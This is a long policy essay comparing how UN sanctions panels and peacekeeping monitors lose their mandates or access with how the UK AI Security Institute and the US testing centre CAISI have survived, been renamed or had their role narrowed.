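The Iran panel ended in September 2026 without ever having any members. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a "snapback" clause, under which UN sanctions would return automatically if Iran broke the deal, so that no member of the Council could veto them (JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*). Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, along with a panel of experts to monitor them. Appointments to the panel needed consensus. China and Russia rejected eight candidates in April 2026, according to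 diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The Council had also not agreed on a chair for the sanctions committee, so the committee could not work.

The panel was therefore in effect closed from the start. Its mandate ended on 17 September, when Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension that eleven members supported (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The snapback clause protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the panel meant to check whether countries obeyed them.

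Russia says its objection is legal. It argues, with China, that the sanctions ended for good when the resolution behind the nuclear deal expired in October 2025. Iran goes further and claims that the expiry also ended every duty to report on the deal, although the Secretary-General has continued to report (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026)). The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, sees the objection as an attempt to suppress reports that would implicate Russia and China. She also pointed to delayed or refused appointments to the panels for Yemen and the Central African Republic (Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026)). Locetta is not a neutral witness, but in the Syrian, North Korean and Iranian cases the country that cast the veto was protecting either an ally or itself,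 which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

### What replaced them

After each veto, governments that supported the monitoring tried to continue it in a body where no country had a veto. For Syria, they used the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team. In 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. President Assad's government refused to cooperate, so the team had to rely on witnesses, samples, satellite images and other evidence it could get without Syrian help. The team's standing was fairly strong because nearly every country belongs to the OPCW. But unlike the Security Council, the OPCW cannot impose sanctions.

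The replacement for the North Korea panel has much narrower backing. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. The team's evidence comes from those governments and from open sources, according to its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). The team acknowledges that it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it uses. It told 35 countries about its findings before publication and included replies that contained substantial new information.

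The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad in breach of the sanctions. The top of this range is nearly three times the bottom, so the team knows the practice is widespread but not how widespread. The UN panel might not have done much better, since it had no free access to North Korea either.

The bigger loss is in standing, because the UN panel worked for a committee that included Russia and China, while the new team consists entirely of the United States and its partners. The team says that nearly all of North Korea's overseas workers are in China and Russia, so its main findings concern two countries that have no part in it and can easily dismiss the findings as hostile. North Korea has called the report "illegal" and denied that any third party may investigate its dealings with other countries (The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,'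 calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026)). But North Korea also rejects the UN sanctions themselves, so its objection is weak evidence about the team. The team's own eleven governments still want the old panel back, which is stronger evidence. FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* asks the Council to restore the panel in its original strength and structure.

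The team's work may still have some effect. In October 2026 its members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). These governments might have imposed the sanctions anyway, using information they already had.

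A similar body for Iran is only a plan so far. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the United States would form a panel and invite other countries to join, but he did not explain how it would work.

### When the host says no

A peacekeeping mission can have a valid mandate and still be unable to work if its host country stops cooperating. In 2000 the Security Council created a mission (UNMEE) to monitor the ceasefire between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Eritrea grew angry that Ethiopia would not accept an independent commission's ruling on their border, and that nobody enforced it. In 2005 Eritrea banned the mission's helicopters, which left the observers unable to see much of the border zone. It later cut off their fuel, and in early 2008 most of the peacekeepers had to leave Eritrea. When the Council formally ended the mission that July, Eritrea had already made monitoring impossible, even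 though it had no vote on the Council.

Mali's military government took a more direct route in June 2023, when it told the Security Council to withdraw the large UN mission there (MINUSMA) without delay. The Council agreed unanimously two weeks later, and the mission ended at the end of the year. MINUSMA was mainly a stabilisation force, but its staff also investigated human rights abuses. A month before the demand, the UN had published findings, based partly on their work, that Malian troops and foreign fighters had killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura. Mali rejected the findings. The report was probably not the only reason for the expulsion, as relations had been worsening for some time and Mali also complained that the mission had failed to improve security.

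The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL), by contrast, is due to close even though Lebanon's government wants the UN to stay. The force dates from 1978, and its mandate has always needed renewing. In August 2025 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2790, which extended the mandate one last time, to 31 December 2026. Any permanent member could have vetoed a longer extension, so the force's supporters had good reason to accept a final sixteen months, and the unanimous vote does not prove that every member wanted the force to close.

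As of 3 December 2026, UNIFIL's mandate was still due to end on 31 December (NEWSru.co.il, *31 декабря мандат миротворческой миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан*, 2026). Lebanon was still pressing for another UN-mandated force in late November (Kossaify, *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*, 2026), but there was no agreed plan for what would follow (Naharnet, *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan*, 2026). Israel and the United States oppose a new international force (Israel National News, *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal*). Israel has long accused UNIFIL of letting the armed group Hezbollah build up positions near the border, while Lebanese officials fear that UNIFIL's departure will leave a security vacuum.

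The force still had about 7,500 troops in late 2026, and the UN expects them to leave at about 1,000 a month until September 2027. During the withdrawal they may protect UN staff and property and observe the area around their own positions, but they no longer have the general task of monitoring the ceasefire (Libnanews' *UNIFIL*). The resolution setting out the ceasefire terms remains in force, just as the sanctions on North Korea and Iran continued after their panels ended.

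One option is to expand the role of UNTSO, a mission that dates from 1948. It already has observers in Lebanon and needs no renewal, but expanding its work would require a Security Council decision, according to UA.News' *UN mission in Lebanon to end peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31*. UNIFIL said in November that the Council was considering options for future monitoring along the border (The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends* (2026)).

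### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some AI governance proposals use international inspectors as a model. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, suggested that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined how countries have checked compliance with nuclear agreements. Baker concluded that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one, but only if governments prepared well in advance. The preparations include developing ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly in a crisis.

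The IAEA is a permanent organisation that no Security Council veto can end. However, since Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, its inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An AI inspectorate could likewise have a secure legal basis and still be unable to inspect what matters most.

The comparison is strongest on consent and access. AI evaluators today work inside companies by invitation, much as peacekeepers work in a host country. A company that withdraws access after an unwelcome finding would be doing roughly what Eritrea did. The evaluator could keep testing the company's public products, but, like the team that watches North Korea, it would have to infer what is going on from outside.

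The comparison between UN monitors and AI evaluation bodies is weaker on power. A government can pass a law that makes a company open its records, and courts can fine the company if it refuses. Nobody can do this to Russia or the United States, and even weaker states such as Eritrea have managed to resist the UN. Russia could also veto a panel that might have reported on Russia, whereas an AI company has no formal vote on whether a public institute continues and would have to persuade or lobby a government to end it.

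The reasoning about the five vetoes also fits national AI institutes poorly. A single government controls the British institute, so its position is closest to the bottom row of the table, where an open-ended mandate offers little protection. A statute would help, as Lewis's findings on American agencies suggest, because more people would have to agree to a closure. Vetoes would matter much more for an international AI monitor over which both the United States and China held one. Its founders could give it an open-ended mandate and let an official appoint its experts without consensus. They would risk creating another Kashmir mission that nobody can close, but that mission is small, and keeping a useless monitor for decades is probably a less harmful mistake than losing a useful one just when it reports something important.

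Private evaluators already face something like an expiry date, because they get access through one-off contracts that run out. The company they inspect can refuse to sign another without giving a reason.

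## Why organisations keep going once they exist

The British government could close the AI Security Institute fairly easily. No law created it, so Parliament would probably not need to vote, and no foreign government has a say. Yet the institute has lasted under three prime ministers. Many public bodies survive without such protections because closing them is more trouble than leaving them alone. *A theory of termination in the policy process* (DeLeon, 1977) gives six reasons: people dislike thinking about endings, founders build institutions to last, organisations adapt to avoid closure, their defenders form coalitions, legal procedures get in the way, and closing a body costs money. Some of these reasons fit an old government bureau much better than a small AI institute whose staff can leave for companies.

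### Why closing a body is unattractive

The people who would lose from a closure are usually much more aware of what is at stake than those who would gain. The British institute costs £66m a year, or about £1 for each person in the country. Nobody is likely to campaign for that saving, but more than 100 technical staff have a direct interest in keeping the institute open. Kaufman thought that agency staff could be formidable opponents of closure, because they often believe in their work and can call on allies among their clients, their profession and the legislators who oversee them.

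This force is probably weaker in AI. A mine safety inspector might struggle to find another employer who needs the same skills, but an AI tester could join a developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. People who accepted lower pay may care a lot about the mission and fight for it. But they could also leave as soon as trouble appears, and the institute would then be open with nobody able to do the work.

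The companies that the institute tests also benefit from it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents published with recent models, list several weaknesses that the institute found. Developers get this expert testing for free, which gives them a reason to defend the institute. Their support helps it survive, but it would be worrying if the institute came to depend on that support.

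Closing a body can also mean paying to rebuild its expertise later. That cost is a better reason to keep the body open than the money already spent on training people, which is gone either way, though politicians may treat past spending as a reason too. Some of the AI Security Institute's expertise would survive a closure, because the institute publishes many of its testing tools, including Inspect, for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its tools. Staff could take much of the remaining knowledge to a non-profit or a company. The institute's relationships with developers and the security services would be harder to replace.

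Other offices may also rely on a body's work. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyberattacks, and, according to Transformer, contributes to the work of regulators. If the institute closed, they would have to find technical advice elsewhere or do without it. None of them pays for the institute, so they have good reason to want it to continue.

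An organisation's routines also affect whether it survives. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that organisations exist, despite the expense of running them, because they are reliable and accountable. *Organizational Ecology* explains that, in their theory, reliability means delivering work of predictable quality on time, and accountability means being able to document and reconstruct how decisions were made. Both require people to do things in much the same way each time, which makes an organisation slow to change. Organisations without stable routines tend to fail, so most survivors have this inertia. In this theory, inertia is therefore a result of selection, and large changes are dangerous because they disrupt the routines that earned outside support.

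An AI evaluator has to keep updating its tests, because new models soon master the old ones. But if it changes its methods too often, nobody can compare this year's results with last year's. Hannan and Freeman's theory suggests that an evaluator should keep its procedures for recording and checking results stable while it replaces the tests.

Closing a body can also look like giving up on a problem. The political scientist Eugene Bardach argued in 1976 that politicians have little incentive to admit that an earlier policy was a mistake, and are reluctant to harm people who have come to rely on it. A minister who closed an AI testing institute would risk being blamed for the next serious incident. This risk has grown quickly. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in November 2026 that it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent AI had become as an issue since he took office in July, according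 to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The risk could fall again if a year or two passed without a major incident. A government can also avoid most of the political damage by leaving the body open and cutting its money or powers.

Obscurity is a less convincing explanation for why small, cheap bodies survive. It does help, because legislators can't examine every item in a large budget and often start from last year's figure. But Lewis notes that large agencies are harder to close because more people depend on them. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, named cost, inefficiency and ideology as the reasons for ending programmes, and thought ideology mattered most. If he was right, being cheap offers little protection from a government that dislikes what a body does. The British institute is also no longer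 obscure, as the prime minister quotes its advice and the October 2026 budget included another £120m for it.

Inertia also helps explain why agencies based on statute last longer. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) argued that Congress rarely revisits a major law after passing it.

### Finding a new task

An organisation that has achieved its goal can survive by adopting a new one. Sociologists call this goal succession, and the standard example is an American polio charity.

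Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. By 1954 it received nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although polio was a smaller threat to public health than tuberculosis or heart disease (PBS's *Polio crusade*). In 1955 the Salk vaccine proved effective, and the foundation had to choose between closing and finding other work.

David Sills, a sociologist at Columbia University, studied the foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957). According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, he addressed what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job. Sills thought the foundation could take on a new goal, partly because many volunteers valued the organisation and its way of working as well as the fight against polio. Closing it would have broken up a huge network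 of fundraisers who had just helped to defeat the disease.

The foundation survived, but according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*, it lost donations, volunteers and public support when it first broadened its mission, then recovered after concentrating on birth defects. Supporters apparently wanted a specific problem to solve. *March of Dimes begins* (Vigue, 2022) dates the change of focus to 1958 and the official adoption of the name March of Dimes to 1979.

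AI evaluators are unlikely to finish their main task soon, so they need goal succession less than the polio foundation did. They could still drift into other work that governments value more. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister gave the institute a role in planning how to contain AI agents that attack other systems. On 30 November Burnham gave it the added tasks of working on new international standards and helping other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This work makes the institute more useful and probably harder to close, but it could also take people away from testing, since the same few experts may be best qualified for all of it.

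### Why new organisations are fragile

The forces that protect established organisations take time to develop. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organisations face a "liability of newness". Their staff have to learn unfamiliar roles and work with people they do not yet trust, and they lack settled relationships with the outsiders they depend on. An AI evaluator also belongs to a new profession, so it can't copy an older body's methods.

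Later researchers disagreed about how an organisation's risk of closing changes with age. Henderson (1999), in *Firm strategy and age dependence*, describes two rival theories. Under the "liability of adolescence", an organisation's initial money and goodwill protect it for a while, and the danger grows as they run out. Under the "liability of obsolescence", the world changes and an old organisation no longer fits it. Hannan (1998), in *Rethinking Age Dependence in Organizational Mortality*, found the evidence divided among these patterns. The peak at about five years that Carpenter and Lewis found for American agencies looks most like adolescence. AI evaluators could face both problems at once, since their methods may be out of date before the evaluators are five years old.

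Governments also close new bodies that their own party set up. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, followed 63 federal organisations created during Roosevelt's first term. About half were gone within 12 years, before the Republicans controlled either Congress or the presidency. Some were emergency relief bodies that probably had no reason to last. Even so, the results show that keeping its founders' party in government is not enough to save a body.

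Boin and colleagues also found that the effects of an organisation's design changed as it aged, and concluded that the ability to adapt matters as much as clever design. This partly supports Kaufman's view that adaptable agencies survive, but it is in tension with Hannan and Freeman's warning about change. The two views may be compatible if small adjustments help an organisation survive and a complete change of purpose endangers it. The polio foundation's history roughly fits this pattern.

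### From taskforce to institute

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023, with the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls the first publicly backed body of its kind. The institute took over the safety research, while the science and technology department kept the taskforce's work on using AI in public services.

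| Date | Event | What changed | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Taskforce becomes AI Safety Institute | A temporary team became a standing body with a narrower task | Safety research, Hogarth as chair |
| July 2024 | Labour wins the general election | Ministers | Name, department, model testing |
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute | Name, new crime team, stated limits on its scope | Department, chair, model testing |
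| July 2026 | Andy Burnham replaces Keir Starmer | Prime minister | Department, lack of a statute |

Lewis's finding about hostile successors applies only loosely to the 2024 change of government, because Labour had not opposed the institute's creation. The institute was also less than a year old and cheap to run, and closing it would have made Labour look less serious about AI than the Conservatives. Nobody has published evidence on which of these reasons mattered most, and ministers may never have seriously considered closing it.

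Labour promised broad AI legislation, which could have given the institute a statutory basis. The bill had still not appeared by September 2026, with Burnham as prime minister (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). The institute was still a research organisation inside the department in November, when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. It therefore has no legal protection if its strong political support fades.

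Strong support at home did not fully protect the institute's work. The Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from accessing some frontier models, but the institute had resumed testing by October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "security" better described the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and a separate agreement with Anthropic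 on using AI to help the economy grow. The government also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Supporters saw the new name mostly as a clearer label. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" (TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*), and other defenders pointed out that security had been central from the start. In their view, the name also made the institute's purpose easier to explain to defence and police officials, whose help it needed.

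Critics thought the government was abandoning part of the institute's job. TechRadar argued that "safety" had also covered misinformation and the wider effects of AI on society. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* connected the new name to Britain's refusal that week to sign an international declaration on open and ethical AI, and suggested that the government was following the United States towards lighter regulation. According to Improve the News' *UK*, others called the renaming an attempt to appease Washington and warned that biased systems would go unexamined.

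The institute's later work supports Kyle more than his critics. Computing expected the institute to turn to cybersecurity and crime, but in June 2026 its list of research areas still included whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control them, how they might influence human views, and how society can become more resilient. The critics were right about bias, which the government had openly excluded and which is not on the list. The list also doesn't show how many people work on each topic, so the government could greatly reduce work on a topic without removing it.

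Boin and colleagues, like Lewis, would not count the renaming as an ending. The institute kept most of its work under the new name, whereas the polio foundation changed its work and kept its official name for two decades.

The international network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024 has also been renamed. By May 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The new name describes what members do but not why they do it. This probably makes membership easier for governments that dislike the word "safety", including the American one, which has renamed its own centre. Cooperation has continued under the vaguer name, and the British institute still shares its testing methods through the network. But members could find it harder to object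 if the network gradually stopped working on the most serious risks, because nothing in its name commits it to that work.

### When survival is a fault

Some bodies last too long. The United States created a helium reserve in the 1920s to supply its airships, and Congress did not vote to end it until the 1990s. Setting an expiry date, known as a sunset clause, does not always prevent this. Eleven of the organisations that Boin and colleagues studied started with one, and they lasted nearly 22 years on average. Routine renewal can turn a temporary body into a lasting one when nobody has a strong reason to object.

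DeLeon proposed giving agencies incentives to evaluate their own programmes and end those that were not working. That is a lot to expect of staff whose jobs depend on the result. It may be more realistic for AI testers, who could find other work fairly easily. A government could also promise to move them to whichever body took over their work, such as a future regulator with legal powers.

A more immediate danger is that a respected testing institute makes oversight look stronger than it is, which could make gaps in regulation easier to ignore. People who hear that government experts test new models may assume that someone can stop an unsafe release, but the British institute cannot do so. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. When ministers announced new AI protections that month, Nuala Polo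 of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

It could also draw attention to them. In November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham had the letter published and used it to argue for an international agreement that would let independent experts check developers' work. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the institute exists mainly to reassure people. But Burnham only asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards, and the companies can still refuse.

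## How the mandate of the US testing centre was narrowed without closing it

The American testing centre is still open under its third name. Since April 2026 it has lost two directors, some of its freedom to publish and part of its role in government testing. Congress did not vote on any of these changes. No statute establishes the centre, so the Commerce Department can reorganise it, and the White House can tell the department what to do.

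Several of the steps below rest on people who spoke to reporters without giving their names.

| Date | Step | What it affected | Testing | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute | Legal basis: an executive decision | Began after the launch | Official |
| June 2025 | Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Mandate | Continued | Official |
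| April 2026 | Director Collin Burns leaves within days | Leadership | Continued | Departure confirmed by events, reasons from unnamed sources |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order gives cyber testing roles to other agencies | Mandate | Continued, with a classified process elsewhere | Official |
| Reported 9 June 2026 | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing assessments | Publication | Continued internally | Unnamed sources |
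| 20 July 2026 | Director Chris Fall's resignation becomes public | Leadership | Continued | Department spokesperson |
| Autumn 2026 | New name, with "Super Intelligence" in it | Name | No reported stop | Press report, exact date unclear |
| Reported 8 November 2026 | Centre reports informally to a White House office | Reporting line | No reported stop | Two unnamed former officials |

### From safety to standards

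The Biden administration placed the original institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but the institute stayed open.

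In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and continued to test models under voluntary agreements.

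In his statement, Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which left less room for dangers that nobody had yet demonstrated. He also added promotional work to its mandate. The centre would be the industry's main contact in government, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help the United States dominate international AI standards. It is hard to test a company's products impartially while defending its interests abroad. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

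### A director removed and a new testing process

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director, and four days later the White House asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Some officials thought the real cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. There is also a respectable argument against letting a company's former employee run the tests of its models. Chris Fall, an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, replaced Burns.

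The administration was already becoming less relaxed about AI, mainly because models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. In May the centre announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI testing.

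CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* describes a draft of that order from May. Companies could have volunteered new models for 90 days of government study before release. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would have run classified evaluations, and NIST would have helped define which models the scheme covered. Trump postponed the signing hours before the planned announcement, saying he disliked parts of the order and worried it could hurt American companies competing with China.

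According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models. These agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The May draft gave NIST a part in defining covered models, but the letter's summary of the order does not list NIST among the agencies that now do so.

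There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which knows more about hacking than a small civilian centre does. Lutnick's statement had also put the centre in charge only of unclassified evaluations. But outsiders will rarely see the results of a classified process, so moving the most sensitive tests into one reduces what the public learns, even if the centre keeps all its own work. According to the Journal's sources, some officials also complained to colleagues that, under the order, a new group would do what the centre was already doing.

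In July, Transformer noted reports that the centre would still have a "crucial" role in the voluntary testing standards that followed. The public could not check this because the White House finalised the testing framework in August without releasing it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

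### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the new order. The claim originated in that article. Budd's letter of 26 June cites it, and Transformer repeats the claim without naming a source who confirms it. In a statement to the Journal, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the claim. She said that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and praised Cairncross's work.

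The halt, if it happened as described, was incomplete or short. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but gives the Chinese developer's market value as of 17 July, so it was probably published after that. On 23 July the centre and its British counterpart released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which they updated on 12 August. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

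Both assessments are of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. An exception for Chinese models would suit the administration, which would welcome reports that show American companies ahead more than a report that an American company's safeguards were easy to break. The centre's public work had already been shifting toward Chinese models before the halt. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two later CAISI evaluations that Budd's letter mentions, from September 2025 and May 2026, were both of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

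CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is good evidence that testing continued. The centre compared the model's capabilities with those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It used versions of these three models with system-level safeguards switched off. The public versions have them on, so the centre must still have had special access when it ran the tests. Two people familiar with its work also told Transformer in July that testing and research were continuing as before.

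The two assessments show no sign that officials distorted the results. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) at its release, and found it harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. A centre that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would not have reported this. The British institute also put its name to the Kimi assessment, so an American official who wanted to alter a result in it would have needed British cooperation. But we cannot tell from either assessment whether the centre wrote other reports that officials withheld.

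Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. The case for secrecy is that a detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail could help attackers. This would justify delaying or shortening some reports, but it is a weaker reason to withhold whole assessments.

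ABC News still said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Perhaps the centre published nothing after the August update, or perhaps ABC News was referring mainly to its work on American systems. The same Associated Press report dated Congress's questions about the missing publications to August, although Budd had written in June.

### An empty post, a new name and a White House office

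Fall resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, everyone had understood his appointment as interim from the start. If so, his resignation is much weaker evidence of political pressure than Burns's removal. The failure to replace him is more worrying. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while still running the parent agency. He had reportedly spent the previous weeks evaluating candidates for the permanent post, but it was still vacant in November. An acting head who also has to protect the parent agency may be reluctant to fight the White House over one report.

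The centre had trouble influencing decisions even when Fall was in charge. Transformer reports that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results apparently had little effect. OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding weaknesses in their recent models, but the same documents listed none found by CAISI.

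The "Super Intelligence" in the centre's latest name (CAISSI) probably comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, which RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes. According to the order, today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". By the next afternoon, the term was the title of the standards agency's general page on the subject, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). The 2025 reform changed the centre's tasks, but there is no evidence that the new name did so or that it stopped any testing.

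The informal reporting line to the White House could matter more, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from two former officials, to whom the Associated Press granted anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The AP did not name the office involved. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

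An informal arrangement would make it harder to detect the altered or muted findings that critics fear. Congress could demand to see a written order to change a result, but there might be no record of a conversation about what the president's staff would prefer. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in this area.

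The Mythos episode gives some support to those who hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre prominence and money. Influence inside government matters because the centre's tests are of limited use if decision-makers ignore them, but the centre could gain that influence and still be unable to publish unwelcome results. The first reports on American models under the new arrangement, if there are any, will be better evidence of whether it can publish such results than White House statements.

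### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The administration dealt with another review body much more abruptly. Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks, much as accident investigators study plane crashes. Its part-time members were government officials and private security experts. The board could embarrass companies, although it had no power to make them give evidence. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into senior American officials' email, and called the company's security culture inadequate.

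In January 2025 the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. On Trump's first day back in office, the department dismissed all the members of the board and of its AI Safety and Security Board. In its memo, the department cited the misuse of resources and the need to prioritise national security, and invited the departing members to reapply. The investigation stopped before the board could report.

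The memo covered every advisory committee in the department, so it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to end this particular inquiry. The department may not have considered what the board was working on, though the result for the public was the same as if someone had stopped the inquiry on purpose.

The board lost its members in a day while the centre went on testing, probably because of how the two bodies worked. Their legal form does not explain the difference, since both rested on executive decisions. The centre can continue without a director because it has permanent staff, its own tests and agreements with developers, whereas the board could do nothing without its members. The centre also had a powerful defender in OpenAI, which talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power, according to the Journal's sources.

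The government also has less reason to close a testing centre than a board that publishes investigations, because it can use the centre's results privately and closing it would waste the centre's expertise. An official who objects only to public criticism of American companies can get most of what they want by stopping the centre from publishing.

### Formal and de facto independence

Fabrizio Gilardi (2002), in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies*, measured the formal independence of regulators with an index that averages five scores, each between 0 and 1. The scores cover the status of the agency's head, the status of its management board, its relationship with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and its regulatory powers. An agency scores higher if, for example, its head has a long fixed term and ministers cannot dismiss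 the head over policy.

The American centre would score close to zero for formal independence. No statute protects its director, it has no board of its own, it sits inside a department that controls its budget, and it cannot regulate anyone. The Cyber Safety Review Board would not have scored much higher. The centre's score would have been about the same in 2024 as in late 2026, although its situation had changed a great deal. It had hardly any formal protections to remove, so officials could reduce its independence in practice without changing the rules.

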